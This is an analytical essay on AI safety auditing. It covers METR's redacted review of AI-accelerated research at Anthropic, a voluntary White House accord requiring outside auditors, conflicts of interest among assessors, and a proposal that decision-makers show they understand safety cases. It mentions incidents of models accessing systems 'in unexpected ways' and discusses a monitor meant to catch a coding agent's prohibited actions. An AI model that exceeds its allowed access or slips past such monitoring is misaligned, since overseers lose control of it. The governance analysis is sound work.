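On November 5, alongside its review of the August risk report, METR published a broader assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details might help rival developers move faster.

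The restriction limited what METR's readers could see. METR itself had seen the evidence and could share its main conclusions freely, so this differed from a company restricting its auditor's work. Financial auditors also keep most of their evidence private, and investors rarely object, but the PCAOB inspects the auditors' files and can punish them for poor work. Nobody has equivalent power to inspect METR's files and check whether its conclusions follow from the redacted evidence.

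This matters because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Another competent team might have read the same evidence differently. Cotra argued in September that outsiders should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, scientists can also tell which evaluators are rigorous and which are too friendly. The November assessment fell well short of Cotra's standard, though METR was not obviously at fault.

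METR had at least secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust. That is much better than a report with undisclosed omissions.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is also plausible, since other developers could copy a published method that doubles the pace of AI research. The best solution is probably for a second reader, such as a state institute or another evaluator, to see the unredacted evidence and publish a short statement on whether METR's conclusions follow from it. The second reader would not need the right to publish the evidence.

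Evaluators also face limits on what they may examine, as METR did with OpenAI's safeguards after the Hugging Face attack. A narrow scope does harm when readers think the evaluation covered more than it did, so the first page of an evaluator's report should list what was left out, who made that choice, and why.

When developers and evaluators still disagree, the AI industry could adopt the British rule on nuclear safety committees. A developer could release a model against an evaluator's advice, but would first have to tell a regulator which finding it rejected and why. If there were no suitable regulator, it could publish this explanation instead. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to explain publicly why it thought its argument about automated research was good enough, or fix the argument before release. Evaluators would need to see the safety case before release, which did not happen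 in METR's reviews of Opus 4.6.

### The White House accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to bring in outside auditors in an accord they signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the accord's four layers as controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and at most "morally binding". It originally had no deadlines, but Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on December 3.

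| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

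On paper, these commitments cover all three jobs. The internal team can measure, the auditor can judge, and the board committee can make sure managers act. The controls are also aimed at the kind of behavior seen in the summer's incidents. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they are meant to ensure that models don't access digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways".

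Each company must hire an auditor by the end of December but has until the end of January to set its minimum standards, so the auditor may have no standard to apply for up to a month. The auditor could use that time to object to a standard that is too lenient, but if it helps to write the standard, it will later be judging its own work. The word "internal" also suggests that each company will set its own standards, in which case six companies could all pass under very different requirements. As Stan points out, there is also no deadline for the auditors to finish.

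The auditor's role is unclear as well. The White House statement describes the companies hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor who watches the models every day and raises the alarm is one of the company's safeguards, so somebody else would have to judge how well the auditor does that job. For the same reason, a financial auditor's work doesn't count as part of a company's internal control.

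The sharpest criticism comes from Desai (2026), who has a stake in the answer. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to make an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope, runs some tests and issues a favorable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. There would be even more reason for doubt if the same firm had helped design the controls.

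Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance services, and discloses this in the article. Stricter rules on qualifications would probably bring the firm business. The gaps Desai identifies still matter, but the proposed remedies need closer scrutiny. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent review of the assessors' work, with accreditation "where appropriate". Disclosure and review of the assessors would answer the question that the redactions at Anthropic raised. Accreditation could help too, but if it rewards experience with conventional controls, it may admit large audit firms and exclude the small groups that know most about frontier models. Desai concedes that technical evaluators and assurance professionals both have useful expertise, and that neither background is enough for every part of an AI system.

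A developer can answer these questions in its contract with an auditor, without waiting for the accord. The contract could name the criterion and the systems in scope, guarantee access to logs, set a date for the verdict, and let the auditor publish an adverse verdict. It could also make the auditor hard to dismiss during an audit. If the developer ended the contract early, the public would at least have a reason to ask what the auditor had found.

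The government may eventually play a larger role. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Such a board could inspect the auditors, much as the PCAOB inspects financial auditors. If it only receives their reports, it will have little way to tell a rigorous audit from a lenient one.

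### Does the person deciding understand the case?

An excellent audit is of little use if the executive who reads it doesn't understand it. A good safety case used to be fair evidence that somebody understood the system, because people had to understand it to write the case. Barrett and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper on understanding that this is no longer safe to assume. Developers work under time pressure, and AI can now produce documents that look coherent without anyone having thought them through.

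They propose that the person who makes the decision should write a "Personal Understanding Statement". This is a small safety case whose top claim is that the decision-maker understands enough to make this decision. It covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and the choice of how to frame the decision. For each of these, the decision-maker has to show that they can explain it, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. The decision-maker must also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. They can rely on experts for some of the understanding if they have good grounds to.

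With the coding agent, an examiner might ask the head of safety, "If the database tool stopped sending actions to the monitor, which claims in our safety case would lose their support?" Someone who had only read the summary would probably name the claim about detection, while someone who understood the argument would also name the claim that the agent rarely attempts prohibited actions, because the company counts attempts by counting alerts. The question takes a minute to ask, and repeating that the monitor catches 95 percent is not a good answer to it.

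Barrett and colleagues applied the method to their imaginary robotics company and devised tests for every part of the statement. No one has taken the tests yet, so it is unknown whether they are practical or whether people who pass make better decisions. An executive could also prepare for the likely questions and learn little else.

The outside auditor is a better choice to set and mark the tests than the head of safety's own staff, who will find it hard to fail their boss. The auditor also already knows the weak points in the case and can ask about them. The auditor could then record the result beside the verdict on the safeguard, so that a later investigator can see whether the person who approved the release knew what the auditor had found.
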